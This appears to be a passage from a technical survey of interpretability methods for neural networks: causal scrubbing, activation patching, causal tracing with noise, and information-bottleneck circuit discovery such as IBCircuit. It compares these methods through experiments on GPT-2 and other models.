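3. Treat each chosen input as the new reference for that component, and do the same with whatever feeds into it, back to the original tokens.
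4. Compute the output from this patchwork, and average the performance over many runs.

Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Testing the most detailed explanation combined component outputs from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Performance was scored on a scale where 100% is the normal network's loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, and the two combined scored 72%. The score fell because a more specific explanation permits more replacements, and so has more chances to be wrong.

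The second test was on induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern (predicting "B" after "A B … A"). The usual account of how a two-layer network does this recovered only 35% of the network's performance. Letting the relevant heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and use some further information from the first layer, raised the score to 86%. An ordinary ablation would have confirmed that the induction heads matter, but not shown how incomplete the account was.

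A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component represents. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the right answer, as two heads do on IOI. Scrubbing their outputs removes their harmful influence, which can offset the effect of other omissions. Some tests also need a second matching input that doesn't exist, since there may be only one web page with a particular first name at three particular positions.

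Few researchers have taken up causal scrubbing. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, still considered its score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but saw the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability. The team stopped working on interpretability a few months after the project. Shlegeris suspected that others avoid the method because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad, which Shlegeris thought they were. A reply to the review pointed out that explanations of some very small networks, such as one that does modular arithmetic, had held up quite well.

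### False messages, leaks and missing pairs

An activation from another sentence carries information about that sentence, so resampling can harm the output by inserting misleading information (spoofing) as well as by removing the original information. This makes it better at showing that a component is unimportant than at measuring how important it is. If the network's answer stays the same when a head's output is replaced several times, the network probably isn't relying on that head, unless another one compensates. A large drop in performance is harder to interpret because either the missing information or the misleading information could have caused it.

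Taking the replacement output from a neutrally edited version of the same input reduces spoofing, in which the replacement passes false information to the rest of the model. Li and Janson found that, for the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the gap under this method, called counterfactual ablation. It was a far smaller share of the gap under random resampling. But counterfactual ablation also deletes less information, so the 88.9% figure may understate how much it spoofs. Some researchers want the replacement to mislead the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the MIB benchmark, describes testing circuits with patches that push the model towards the opposite answer.

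Heimersheim and Nanda see an advantage in patching between closely matched prompts, because it leaves most of the original information in place. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that only represent that the answer is a country. The network also needs this second group, so a researcher looking for everything the answer depends on should include it.

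Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, makes the distinction exact for networks that sum their components' contributions into a score. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while deleting it changes the score by its whole contribution on the current input. Neither change bounds the size of the other. For the head that outputs 9 or 11, patching changes the output by at most 2 and deletion by at least 9. But suppose two components each contribute −1 on the current input and +3 on the other, and the sign of their sum is the decision. Patching either one moves the sum from −2 to +2 and flips the decision, whereas deleting either one moves it only to −1 and leaves the decision unchanged.

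Matched edits can also be hard to devise, and for some behaviours they may not exist. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so a patch would overwrite the activation for "city" with the one for "a". Reordering two sentences or misspelling a word causes similar problems. Reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them, are easier because their data already consist of pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, uses the pairs for patching and recommends zero ablation when no pair is available.

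Even a well-matched patch can change the output for an irrelevant reason. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore proposes two controls for the claim that a head carries a particular computation. One patches between prompts that require the same computation but word it differently, and the other between prompts that have the same answer but require different computations. If either control changes the output as much as the main patch, the head may be carrying the wording or the answer instead. The main patch must also change which answer ranks first, because a small shift in probabilities shows only that the patch had some effect.

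### Advice from 2024 and a later test

In their 2024 guide, Heimersheim and Nanda recommended patching with edited prompts over zero ablation, mean ablation and Gaussian noise. One reason was that patching tends to keep the network closer to its normal states, although a mixture of real activations can still fall outside the natural range. Another, specific to Gaussian noise, was Zhang and Nanda's finding that its effect depends heavily on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda advised small edits when exploring, to narrow down what each component tracks, and a wide range of edits when confirming a circuit, so that every variable in the explanation changes. They also warned that a result holds only for the prompts in the experiment.

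Much of this advice has lasted, but it leaves open whether a measured effect still holds when other components have changed. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, for example, it might not do so after an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time generally can't settle this. Patching the earlier head lets the later one recompute its output, and patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its normal value, so neither experiment measures the effect of replacing the later head's output once the earlier head has changed.

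Their remedy takes two more runs, both with the earlier head changed. The later head keeps its clean output in one run and gets the replacement output in the other. The difference between the two results is the later head's effect when the earlier head is changed, which the researcher can compare with its original effect.

Kadu and colleagues tried this on S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. In the median experiment, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest change within an experiment was typically 17.4%. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the results met both size limits they had set in advance. They still call the result exploratory because most changes for the comparison heads were too small to distinguish clearly from rounding error.

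The finding is also limited, because S-inhibition heads work by directing where the name movers attend, and fixing the name mover's output blocks that route. The test therefore covers only how the two heads' outputs combine afterwards. The large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found don't contradict this finding, because in their experiments a patch could still change the later heads' outputs.

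## Adding noise of a fixed size: causal tracing and its tests

Patching needs a second input that matches the first, and for many behaviours nobody can write one. Researchers can instead use random noise to scramble the words that matter in the original input. The best-known method of this kind is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model recalls facts.

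### Three runs of the network

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". Causal tracing runs the network on it three times.

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation and notes the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", before the first layer. Every number in those embeddings gets its own random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. The probability of "Paris" usually falls.
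3. In the restored run, the network gets the same noisy embeddings, but at one layer and one token position the researcher puts back the clean activation. The later layers then compute as usual.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P("Paris") in the clean run − P("Paris") in the corrupted run

indirect effect = P("Paris") in the restored run − P("Paris") in the corrupted run

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.35, the total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.25. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where restoring the clean activation raises the probability most.

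Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, from about 27%. Restoring activations helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from the activations there. At the last subject token, restoring a single residual-stream vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, while restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

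Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at an early layer while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so the clean signal there seems to help only through the MLP blocks above. They hypothesised that the middle MLP blocks store facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

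### Noise in the input, a score for the component

Causal tracing adds noise only to the input, then scores a component by restoring its clean activation. Adding noise directly to a head's output instead measures how much the answer depends on that head's signal. Methods that learn a noise level for each component add noise directly in this way.

Causal tracing is therefore a form of denoising, so a high score doesn't prove that the network needs the restored activation.

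Adding noise is convenient because the researcher has to know which tokens carry the key information, but doesn't have to find another landmark with the same number of tokens as "The Eiffel Tower". *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses the method to study how models weigh sources, adding noise to the whole text of an analyst's presentation, which would be hard to match token by token. The method has hardly changed since 2022. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) applies noise of three standard deviations to Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same noise to the image tokens of four model families, which reduces accuracy to chance.

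### Noise against swapped words

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the map depends on the noise. They ran the restoration experiments twice, once with Gaussian noise added to the key tokens and once with those tokens replaced by a similar word or name, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise, but hardly peaked at all when words were swapped instead. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

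Restoring layers in windows inflates the peak. With noise and windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times, respectively, the sum of the effects of the same layers restored one by one. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a run of layers also keeps corrupted information from passing through them, or that the layers together do something that none does alone. Either way, the peak measures the effect of the whole window rather than that of its middle layer.

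They then used the IOI task, whose circuit other researchers had already mapped. They corrupted only the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Every flagged head belonged to the known circuit, but the sets differed between the two corruptions. Measuring by logit difference, they used noise to flag one of the two main heads that detect a repeated name, but flagged neither with the swap. Measuring by probability, they flagged two of the four S-inhibition heads with noise and three with the swap. They missed most of the name movers with either corruption.

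With noise, a first-layer head that helps detect the repeated name wrongly appeared to harm the answer. On ordinary sentences, this head attends from the second "John" back to the first, but adding noise to the second "John" largely removed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda think noise is most disruptive in early layers like this one, which receive the noisy embedding directly.

They also looked for signs that noise had broken something further on:

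- On clean sentences, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under the swap they behaved in the same way with the two names' roles exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.
- Putting back the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads restored the logit difference fully after a swap, to 1.04, where 1 is the clean run. After noise, it reached only 0.49.

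The split attention is weaker evidence of wider damage than it looks. If noise had removed only the information about which name occurs twice, the name movers should still have divided their attention about equally between the names. The failed restoration is harder to explain by that loss alone. The S-inhibition heads largely determine where the name movers attend, so restoring their clean outputs should have been enough in both cases. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also sends the name movers other corrupted information, which the S-inhibition heads can't correct, but they call their evidence tentative.

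### Cases that went the other way

Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, simple arithmetic problems to complete. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect in particular MLP layers up to four times as strongly as noise did, while for multiplication the two corruptions nearly agreed. They say they don't claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated, although they think noise could conceivably produce such results.

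Two smaller tasks gave mixed evidence. On the task about years, the swap and the noise identified mostly different heads in GPT-2 small, and only the swap's heads largely matched those found in earlier studies. On the task of completing a Python function's documentation, both corruptions ranked the same two heads near the top, but noise also identified a scattering of others.

The choice of which word to corrupt mattered just as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mention of each name and left the second "John" alone, they found all three name movers with almost every combination of corruption and measure, but found no S-inhibition heads with any of them. Restoration can trace only the information that the corruption removed, so a researcher who tried only one placement of the noise could easily miss half of the circuit.

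Noise even has a small advantage when the researcher measures the probability of the right name. After the swap that probability was only 0.03, so a head that works against the right answer had almost no room to lower it, and one of the two known heads of this kind went unnoticed. Under noise the probability was still 0.13, and both showed up. (Using the logit difference solves the problem for either corruption, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda prefer it.)

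Their advice was to swap words whenever possible and to keep noise for prompts where no similar replacement of the same length exists.

### A constant in place of the noise

Li and Janson suspected a different weakness, that noise removes only part of the information about the subject. They repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with their optimal constant, which does not identify the subject. They trained the constant on 60% of their prompts and tested it on the rest. On the test prompts, the probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

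They scored each restoration by the share of the lost probability that it recovered. The clearest differences came from restoring attention outputs at the last token of the prompt, five layers at a time:

| Attention layers restored | Recovered after noise | Recovered after the constant |
|---|---|---|
| The best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Windows centred on layers 15–23 (average) | 7.0% | 1.7% |

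The best window scores about 3 times as high as the middle layers with noise, and about 25 times as high with the constant. The constant also made the effects of some single layers visible, with attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8% when restored alone. Under noise, the effects of single layers are so small that researchers usually restore windows.

Some of the higher peak may come from the training. Li and Janson tuned the constant to make the network perform as well as possible with the component restored, which favours high scores. But this doesn't obviously explain why the scores in the middle layers fall.

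### How leftover information could blur the map

Noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings has nine times their variance, but it is added to the original embedding and doesn't replace it. Suppose, very roughly, that the token embeddings in GPT-2 XL were random vectors of 1,600 numbers. An ideal decoder that compared the whole noisy vector with the vocabulary would identify the original token practically every time, because the noise in each number is independent and most of it would cancel out. A real network is not an ideal decoder, but it may well recover some of the information about the original token.

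Information that survives the noise changes how much a small contribution matters. If the model is choosing between "Paris" and one other answer, restoring a weak component might add 1 to the logit difference, and restoring a strong one might add 6.

- If the corruption leaves the logit difference at 0, the weak component raises the probability of "Paris" from 50% to 73%, and the strong one raises it to nearly 100%. The strong component's effect is about twice as large.
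- If the corruption pushes the logit difference down to −4, the weak component raises the probability from 2% to 5%, and the strong one raises it to 88%. The strong component's effect is now about 30 times as large.

A corruption that removes only part of the model's information can therefore give many unimportant components a modest score, which is the pattern Li and Janson found. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the average probabilities after noise and after the constant were only 3.6 points apart. Noise can also spoof, meaning that it sends false signals through the network, and these may interfere with the one component that carries the answer and so lower the peak score. Their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

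Noise gave a higher peak than swapped words in one study and a lower peak than a constant in the other. These results are compatible, since the first study restored MLP outputs at the subject and the second restored attention outputs at the end of the prompt. But together with the sums in GPT-J, they rule out a simple correction such as halving every score from noise.

### How much noise?

The noise size of three standard deviations is a convention, and researchers can choose another. If the noise is too small, the model still gives the right answer and there is nothing to restore, but if it is too large, the model may stop working properly on any task. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation had too small a total effect to show what individual activations do. Noise from a different distribution, such as a uniform one, gave weaker but usable effects.

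A 2026 experiment shows how strongly the size affects the scores. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Using noise of three standard deviations, they singled out one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer. They then kept that expert fixed and varied the noise:

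| Noise (standard deviations) | Fall in logit difference | Amount the expert restored | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

The share in the last column is the third column divided by the second. The raw score grows almost fivefold from the first row to the last, while the share hardly changes. Raw scores from studies with different noise levels are therefore not comparable, but shares might be. Most of the increase in the raw score comes between one and two standard deviations, and beyond that the exact noise size matters much less.

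This is reassuring about the expert that Lu and colleagues had already chosen, but they didn't repeat the search at other noise levels, so we don't know whether they would have chosen the same one. They also drew the noise only once per prompt, whereas Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws.

A share can become enormous if the noise does little damage on a prompt, because the researcher is then dividing by a number close to zero. *Trust, but Don't Verify* deals with this by capping its most extreme values. When comparing models at equal confidence, Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, leave out facts to which the clean model gives a probability below 0.1.

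Even "three standard deviations" can mean different amounts of noise, because the standard deviation can be measured over different embeddings. Park and Jo measure it over the embeddings of subject tokens, separately for each model. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, use one standard deviation of the whole embedding table. But they replace the original embeddings with noise instead of adding noise to them, so nothing of the original words remains despite the smaller number.

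### Trying a second corruption

The best way to guard against artefacts of the noise is to repeat the experiment with something other than noise, as several recent studies do. Another useful check is to keep the noise and change the input. Kulumba and colleagues did this while tracing a backdoor in which a three-word Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French. When they put the phrase's nine tokens in random order, the effects of all 128 heads they tested were close to zero, so noise alone doesn't explain the effects they found with the real phrase.

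Noise is a natural choice for images, because matched pairs of photographs are harder to find than matched pairs of sentences, though the results have been mixed. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compared noise with pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In the two vision-language models tested, the matched pairs highlighted early and middle MLP layers, while noise highlighted only the last MLP layer. A researcher using noise alone would have concluded that the earlier layers hardly matter.

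*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much closer agreement between types of corruption. Its experiments restore the activations at the text tokens in every layer while the model sees a corrupted image. The model gave the right answer about 95% of the time on questions about where things are and how they relate, whether the image was random pixels, all black or all white. The corruptions differed noticeably only on recognising objects, with 81.9% for random pixels and 91.7% for either plain colour. However, restoring every layer would probably hide the differences between layers that Golovanevsky and colleagues saw.

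*Where To Look?* (2026) tests whether the parts of an image encoder that matter causally also line up with the relevant regions of the picture. The correlation was close to zero under both blur and a noise-based corruption, so the main conclusion held under both, though in one model the correlation changed from slightly positive to slightly negative.

Park and Jo offer the most direct comparison with ablation. They used causal tracing to locate facts in two ordinary language models and two diffusion models, which can fill in masked words in any order. All four had the site that Meng and colleagues found, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. In the diffusion models, Park and Jo also set the MLP outputs at that token to zero, in windows of ten layers, and measured how much worse the models did at giving the right answer. The resulting ranking of the windows agreed closely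 with the ranking from causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98.

This agreement is good evidence for the general region, since the zeroing experiment uses no noise, but it is weaker evidence for particular layers. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so both curves are bound to be smooth, and two smooth curves that peak in roughly the same region will correlate strongly. Knowing the region also isn't enough to decide which layers to edit to change a fact. The layers where editing worked best only partly overlapped with the traced site, so Park and Jo chose them by testing edits directly.

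## Learning how much noise each component can bear: the information bottleneck

In causal tracing, the researcher chooses one noise level in advance and applies it to every prompt. Another group of methods instead learns a separate noise level for each part of the network. Training adds as much noise as possible without spoiling the network's answer, so the parts left with the least noise should be those whose signal the answer depends on.

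The training objective is the information bottleneck, which penalizes any information that gets past the noise. Without this penalty, training could turn all the noise off.

### Heat maps in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used this idea to find which regions of a picture an image classifier relies on. At one middle layer of a trained classifier, they replaced each activation R with a mixture:

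Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance that the activation has over many images. The retention weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes through untouched, and at 0 only noise does. For each picture, they started with every λ at 0.993 and took ten steps of gradient descent to lower

classification loss + β × information that gets through

where β sets how much information costs. The classifier's own weights stayed fixed. The result is a heat map in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree close to zero.

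The maps located objects well. Schulz and colleagues counted the pixels in the box that people had drawn around an object, took the same number of highest-scoring pixels from the map, and measured what share of them lay inside the box. The shares were 62% and 59% for the two classifiers they tested, against 47% and 44% for the best of the older methods.

They also claim to guarantee that the classifier doesn't need regions with scores close to zero. Nobody can compute the exact amount of information in Z, but their formula never underestimates it. So if the formula gives zero for a region, no information from that region got past the noise, and if the classifier still gives the right answer, it doesn't need the region.

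This argument is valid for a score of exactly zero, but the method never produces one because λ always stays slightly above 0. Small amounts of information from many places could add up. Schulz and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier may use a low-scoring region when there is no noise. If a picture shows several objects of the same kind, the method may discard some of them because the others are enough. Duplicate components raise the same problem. A low score therefore means that the network can do without a component given the rest, though it may still use that component when no noise is added.

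Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to text. They learned noise levels for the activations at each token after one layer of Google's BERT, and used them to rank the input words. On film reviews, deleting the top-ranked 11% of tokens lowered the probability of the right label by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for the best rival ranking. On news topics, the rival did slightly better, at 0.036 compared with 0.029. The choice of layer mattered a lot, and on film reviews the rankings were most useful when the noise was added after layer 1, 8 or 9 of the 12.

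A year later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) criticised the method in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. When they moved the noise to earlier layers of an image classifier, the important object in one picture, a broom, faded from the heat map. The information formula assumes that the noisy activations follow a bell curve. This is reasonable deep in the network but less so near the input, where the formula overestimates the information and training removes too much. When they tried the method on a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word, the method gave high scores to practically every word of a film review. Their remedy is to learn the noise in a deep layer first, then use the result to guide a second round of learning on the input itself.

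### IBCircuit: one noise level per component

These methods score parts of a single input. IBCircuit, which Bian and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, scores parts of the network over a whole task. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of the task's inputs and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each component's activation.
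2. Replace each activation h with λh + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with that mean and standard deviation. Each component has its own λ.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the network's normal output and its output with the noise, and add a weighted charge for the information that got through.
4. Adjust every λ at once by gradient descent to lower this total, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat.
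5. Keep the components with the highest λ, up to whatever number the researcher wants.

In the version for components, only attention heads get a λ, so GPT-2 small has 144 λs. Bian and colleagues trained these for 1,300 rounds. A second version gives each connection its own λ, so a head's output can reach one later component almost clean and another almost entirely as noise. Training these took 3,000 rounds.

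The case for IBCircuit is that, unlike patching, its search needs no corrupted versions of the inputs. It also trains all the weights together, so each λ reflects how noisy the other components already are, whereas patching usually tests one component at a time.

The noise has the activation's usual mean and spread, so it should disturb the network less than replacing the activation with zeros, but it doesn't preserve how activations normally vary together.

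### The price of a signal

The charge for information follows from the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions. Consider one number in a component's activation.

Given the activation h, the mixture is Gaussian with mean λh + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. Pure noise has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The more the first distribution differs from the second, the more the mixture reveals about h. For any two Gaussians Q and P,

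KL(Q‖P) = ln(σ_P / σ_Q) + (σ_Q² + (μ_Q − μ_P)²) / (2σ_P²) − 1/2

Write z for the standardised activation, (h − μ)/σ, which is the number of standard deviations between h and its mean. The two means then differ by λσz. Substituting this and cancelling σ gives the price:

price = −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1) / 2

The penalty is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. It is zero at λ = 0 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1, because a noiseless activation could carry unlimited information. Activations far from the mean have a larger penalty, since they stand out from the noise. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.32 nats for an activation at its mean and 0.82 nats for one two standard deviations away.

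Over many inputs z² averages 1, so the average price simplifies to −ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ). If the activation itself follows a Gaussian distribution, there is also an exact formula for the information that gets through, ½ ln(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²). The two compare like this:

| λ | Average price (nats) | Exact information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
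| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

The penalty is slightly too high because it compares the mixture with pure noise instead of with the mixture's own distribution over all inputs, which at λ = 0.5 has only half the variance of pure noise. The excess hardly matters at high λ, but at very low λ the penalty is nearly three times the correct value.

The error can be much larger for activations that aren't Gaussian. The output of the head that produces 9 for one kind of sentence and 11 for another, equally often, can carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, yet at λ = 0.9 the formula gives 2.21 nats. The formula also treats the 64 numbers in a head's activation as independent, so if a head repeats one message in all of them, the formula counts that message 64 times.

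An overestimate doesn't undermine the guarantee that Schulz and colleagues claim, because that guarantee needs only an upper limit. Overestimates matter more for IBCircuit because it ranks components, and the ranking can change if the formula overestimates some of them more than others. Early heads may be especially prone to overestimation if the 2021 critique applies to transformers as well as image classifiers.

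### What a high λ means

The head that outputs 9 or 11 also shows how training would settle on a value of λ. Its output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 0.5, the mixture centres on 9.5 or 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best possible guess about the kind of sentence is right 84% of the time. At λ = 0.7, the best guess is right 99% of the time, and the penalty is 0.99 nats. Raising λ to 0.9 more than doubles the penalty and makes the guess almost no more accurate, so training should settle on a λ well below 0.9, however much the network needs this head.

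Two heads can encode the same yes-or-no message differently, one in a single number and the other repeated across all 64 of its numbers. If each number gets its own independent noise, most of the noise in the second head averages out. A decoder that used all 64 numbers would read the message correctly 98% of the time at λ = 0.2, while the first head needs λ = 0.67 for the same accuracy. The first head therefore ranks far higher, even though the network may depend on both equally.

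Strictly speaking, λ measures how precise a component's signal must be for the network to do the task. This probably tracks importance in most cases, since a component that the task doesn't use can be replaced entirely with noise. λ is less reliable for ranking the components that the task does use.

### An error in the published formula

Bian and colleagues don't print the sum of these prices as the charge for the whole network. With n for the number of components, their formula is

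charge = −log(A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n)

where A = −Σ(1 − λ) and B = Σλz. This can't be right, because A is negative whenever any λ is below 1, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

The mistake comes from the paper's appendix, which first derives the correct penalty for one dimension, the same one as above. It then replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and sums of squares with squares of sums.

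Removing the minus sign from A doesn't fix the formula, because it would then penalize noise instead of information. With 144 heads that all carry only noise, the penalty would be about 72. With every λ at 0.99, it would be only about 0.5, assuming that the heads' activations vary independently.

The experiments evidently used a different penalty. When Bian and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, the average λ fell and the KL divergence rose, as they should under a real penalty on information. The per-dimension penalty is the better starting point for anyone implementing the method from the paper.

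### Noise compared with a soft mask

Before IBCircuit, researchers were already learning soft masks, which give each part of a network a weight between 0 and 1, but most of these methods use no noise. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) introduced subnetwork probing, which multiplies a network's own weights by learned mask values to look for the smallest part of the network that can still do a given task.

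Its mask values come from the hard concrete distribution, which *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) sets out compactly. For each mask value, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute

S = sigmoid((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ) / β)

mask = 1.2 × S − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

Training adjusts θ, while β is fixed here and controls how sharply the values cluster near 0 and 1. With θ = 0 and β = 1, S is just U, and a mask has a 1/12 chance of being exactly 0, a 1/12 chance of being exactly 1, and otherwise falls in between. Raising θ moves the draws towards 1. The objective penalises the probability that a mask isn't zero, and after training, a threshold sets every mask to 0 or 1.

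Multiplying a component's output by a mask pulls it towards zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* adapted the method to blend each component's clean activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt, so a mask of 0 patches in the corrupted activation. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses the same blend. It argues that corrupted activations push the model towards the wrong answer, so the components that survive pruning must distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

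Blending with a constant may remove no information at intermediate mask values. Suppose the head's output, either 9 or 11, is blended with the constant 10 at λ = 0.1. The result is 9.9 or 10.1, and subtracting 9 and multiplying by 10 gives back 9 or 11 exactly. The blend carries a full bit at every λ except 0. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) makes the same point about masks on a network's inputs, where only a mask value of exactly zero is sure to hide an input completely.

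With noise at λ = 0.1, the mixture centres on 9.9 or 10.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the best guess about the kind of sentence is right only 54% of the time. No later calculation can improve on that, because processing can't restore information the noise destroyed. The main theoretical argument for noise is therefore that λ sets a real limit on how much information gets through, and that the limit tightens gradually as λ falls.

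It is less clear how much the difference matters in practice. A frozen network can't learn to undo a blend, so it recovers a shrunken signal only if its existing layers happen to amplify it. This sometimes happens in a transformer, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, so if many components shrink together, the rescaling enlarges what remains. Hard concrete masks partly avoid the problem because they can be exactly 0, which blocks the signal completely.

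The limit also depends on the scale of the signal. If a network could change its outputs from 9 and 11 to 900 and 1,100, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would no longer hide the difference. IBCircuit avoids this problem by freezing the network's weights and scaling the noise to the spread of the component's activations. *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (Murphy, 2026) retrains the network with the noise present, so it has to prevent the network from increasing the scale. Wherever a layer reads the residual stream, the method scales the vector to a fixed length, adds noise and scales it again, so larger activations can't reduce the noise's effect.

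Murphy fixes a total information budget and lets training divide it among the reads, instead of penalizing information. For GPT-2 small, the output stayed close to the original down to a budget of around 10,000 nats. With 25 reads, each of a vector of 768 numbers, that is about half a nat per number. Attention layers generally got a smaller share than the MLP blocks beside them, and the final read before the output got the largest. With a budget of 15,000 nats, both reads in layer 1 and the attention read in layer 11 were the first to drop to the minimum. These results describe a retrained network, so they are only indirect evidence about the original one.

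### Results on GPT-2

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on IOI and Greater-Than, the task about years. They compared it mainly with ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backwards through the network and removes each connection that hardly affects the output.

The first test was whether the methods recover the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. IBCircuit did best on IOI, ahead of ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. On Greater-Than, IBCircuit did worse than ACDC.

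Bian and colleagues then measured the circuits' performance with resample ablation rather than noise. They replaced the activations of everything outside a circuit with activations from randomly chosen corrupted prompts. For IOI, the corrupted prompts had other names, and for Greater-Than, the starting year ended in 01. The evaluation therefore needs corrupted prompts, although the search does not, and it tests the circuit under a different disturbance from the one used to find it.

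On IOI, IBCircuit had a higher logit difference than the other methods for small circuits. With more than 90 heads it fell behind, though its logit difference was still around 4. On Greater-Than it roughly matched ACDC with more than 70 heads and did worse with fewer. Bian and colleagues suggest this is because Greater-Than has many right answers. They may be right, but it isn't obvious why that would matter, since their objective compares the whole output with the normal one and doesn't depend on there being a single right answer.

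IBCircuit's results are stronger for connections, where it did better on both tasks than ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections. On Greater-Than, even very sparse circuits gave the right years over 50 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones, with a KL divergence below 0.15.

Bian and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which of them mattered:

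- Without the charge for information, IBCircuit recovered the known IOI heads only slightly less well. Without the term that keeps the output intact, it did far worse.
- With subnetwork probing's penalty in place of the charge, the circuits for Greater-Than were as good with fewer than 20 heads and clearly worse with more.
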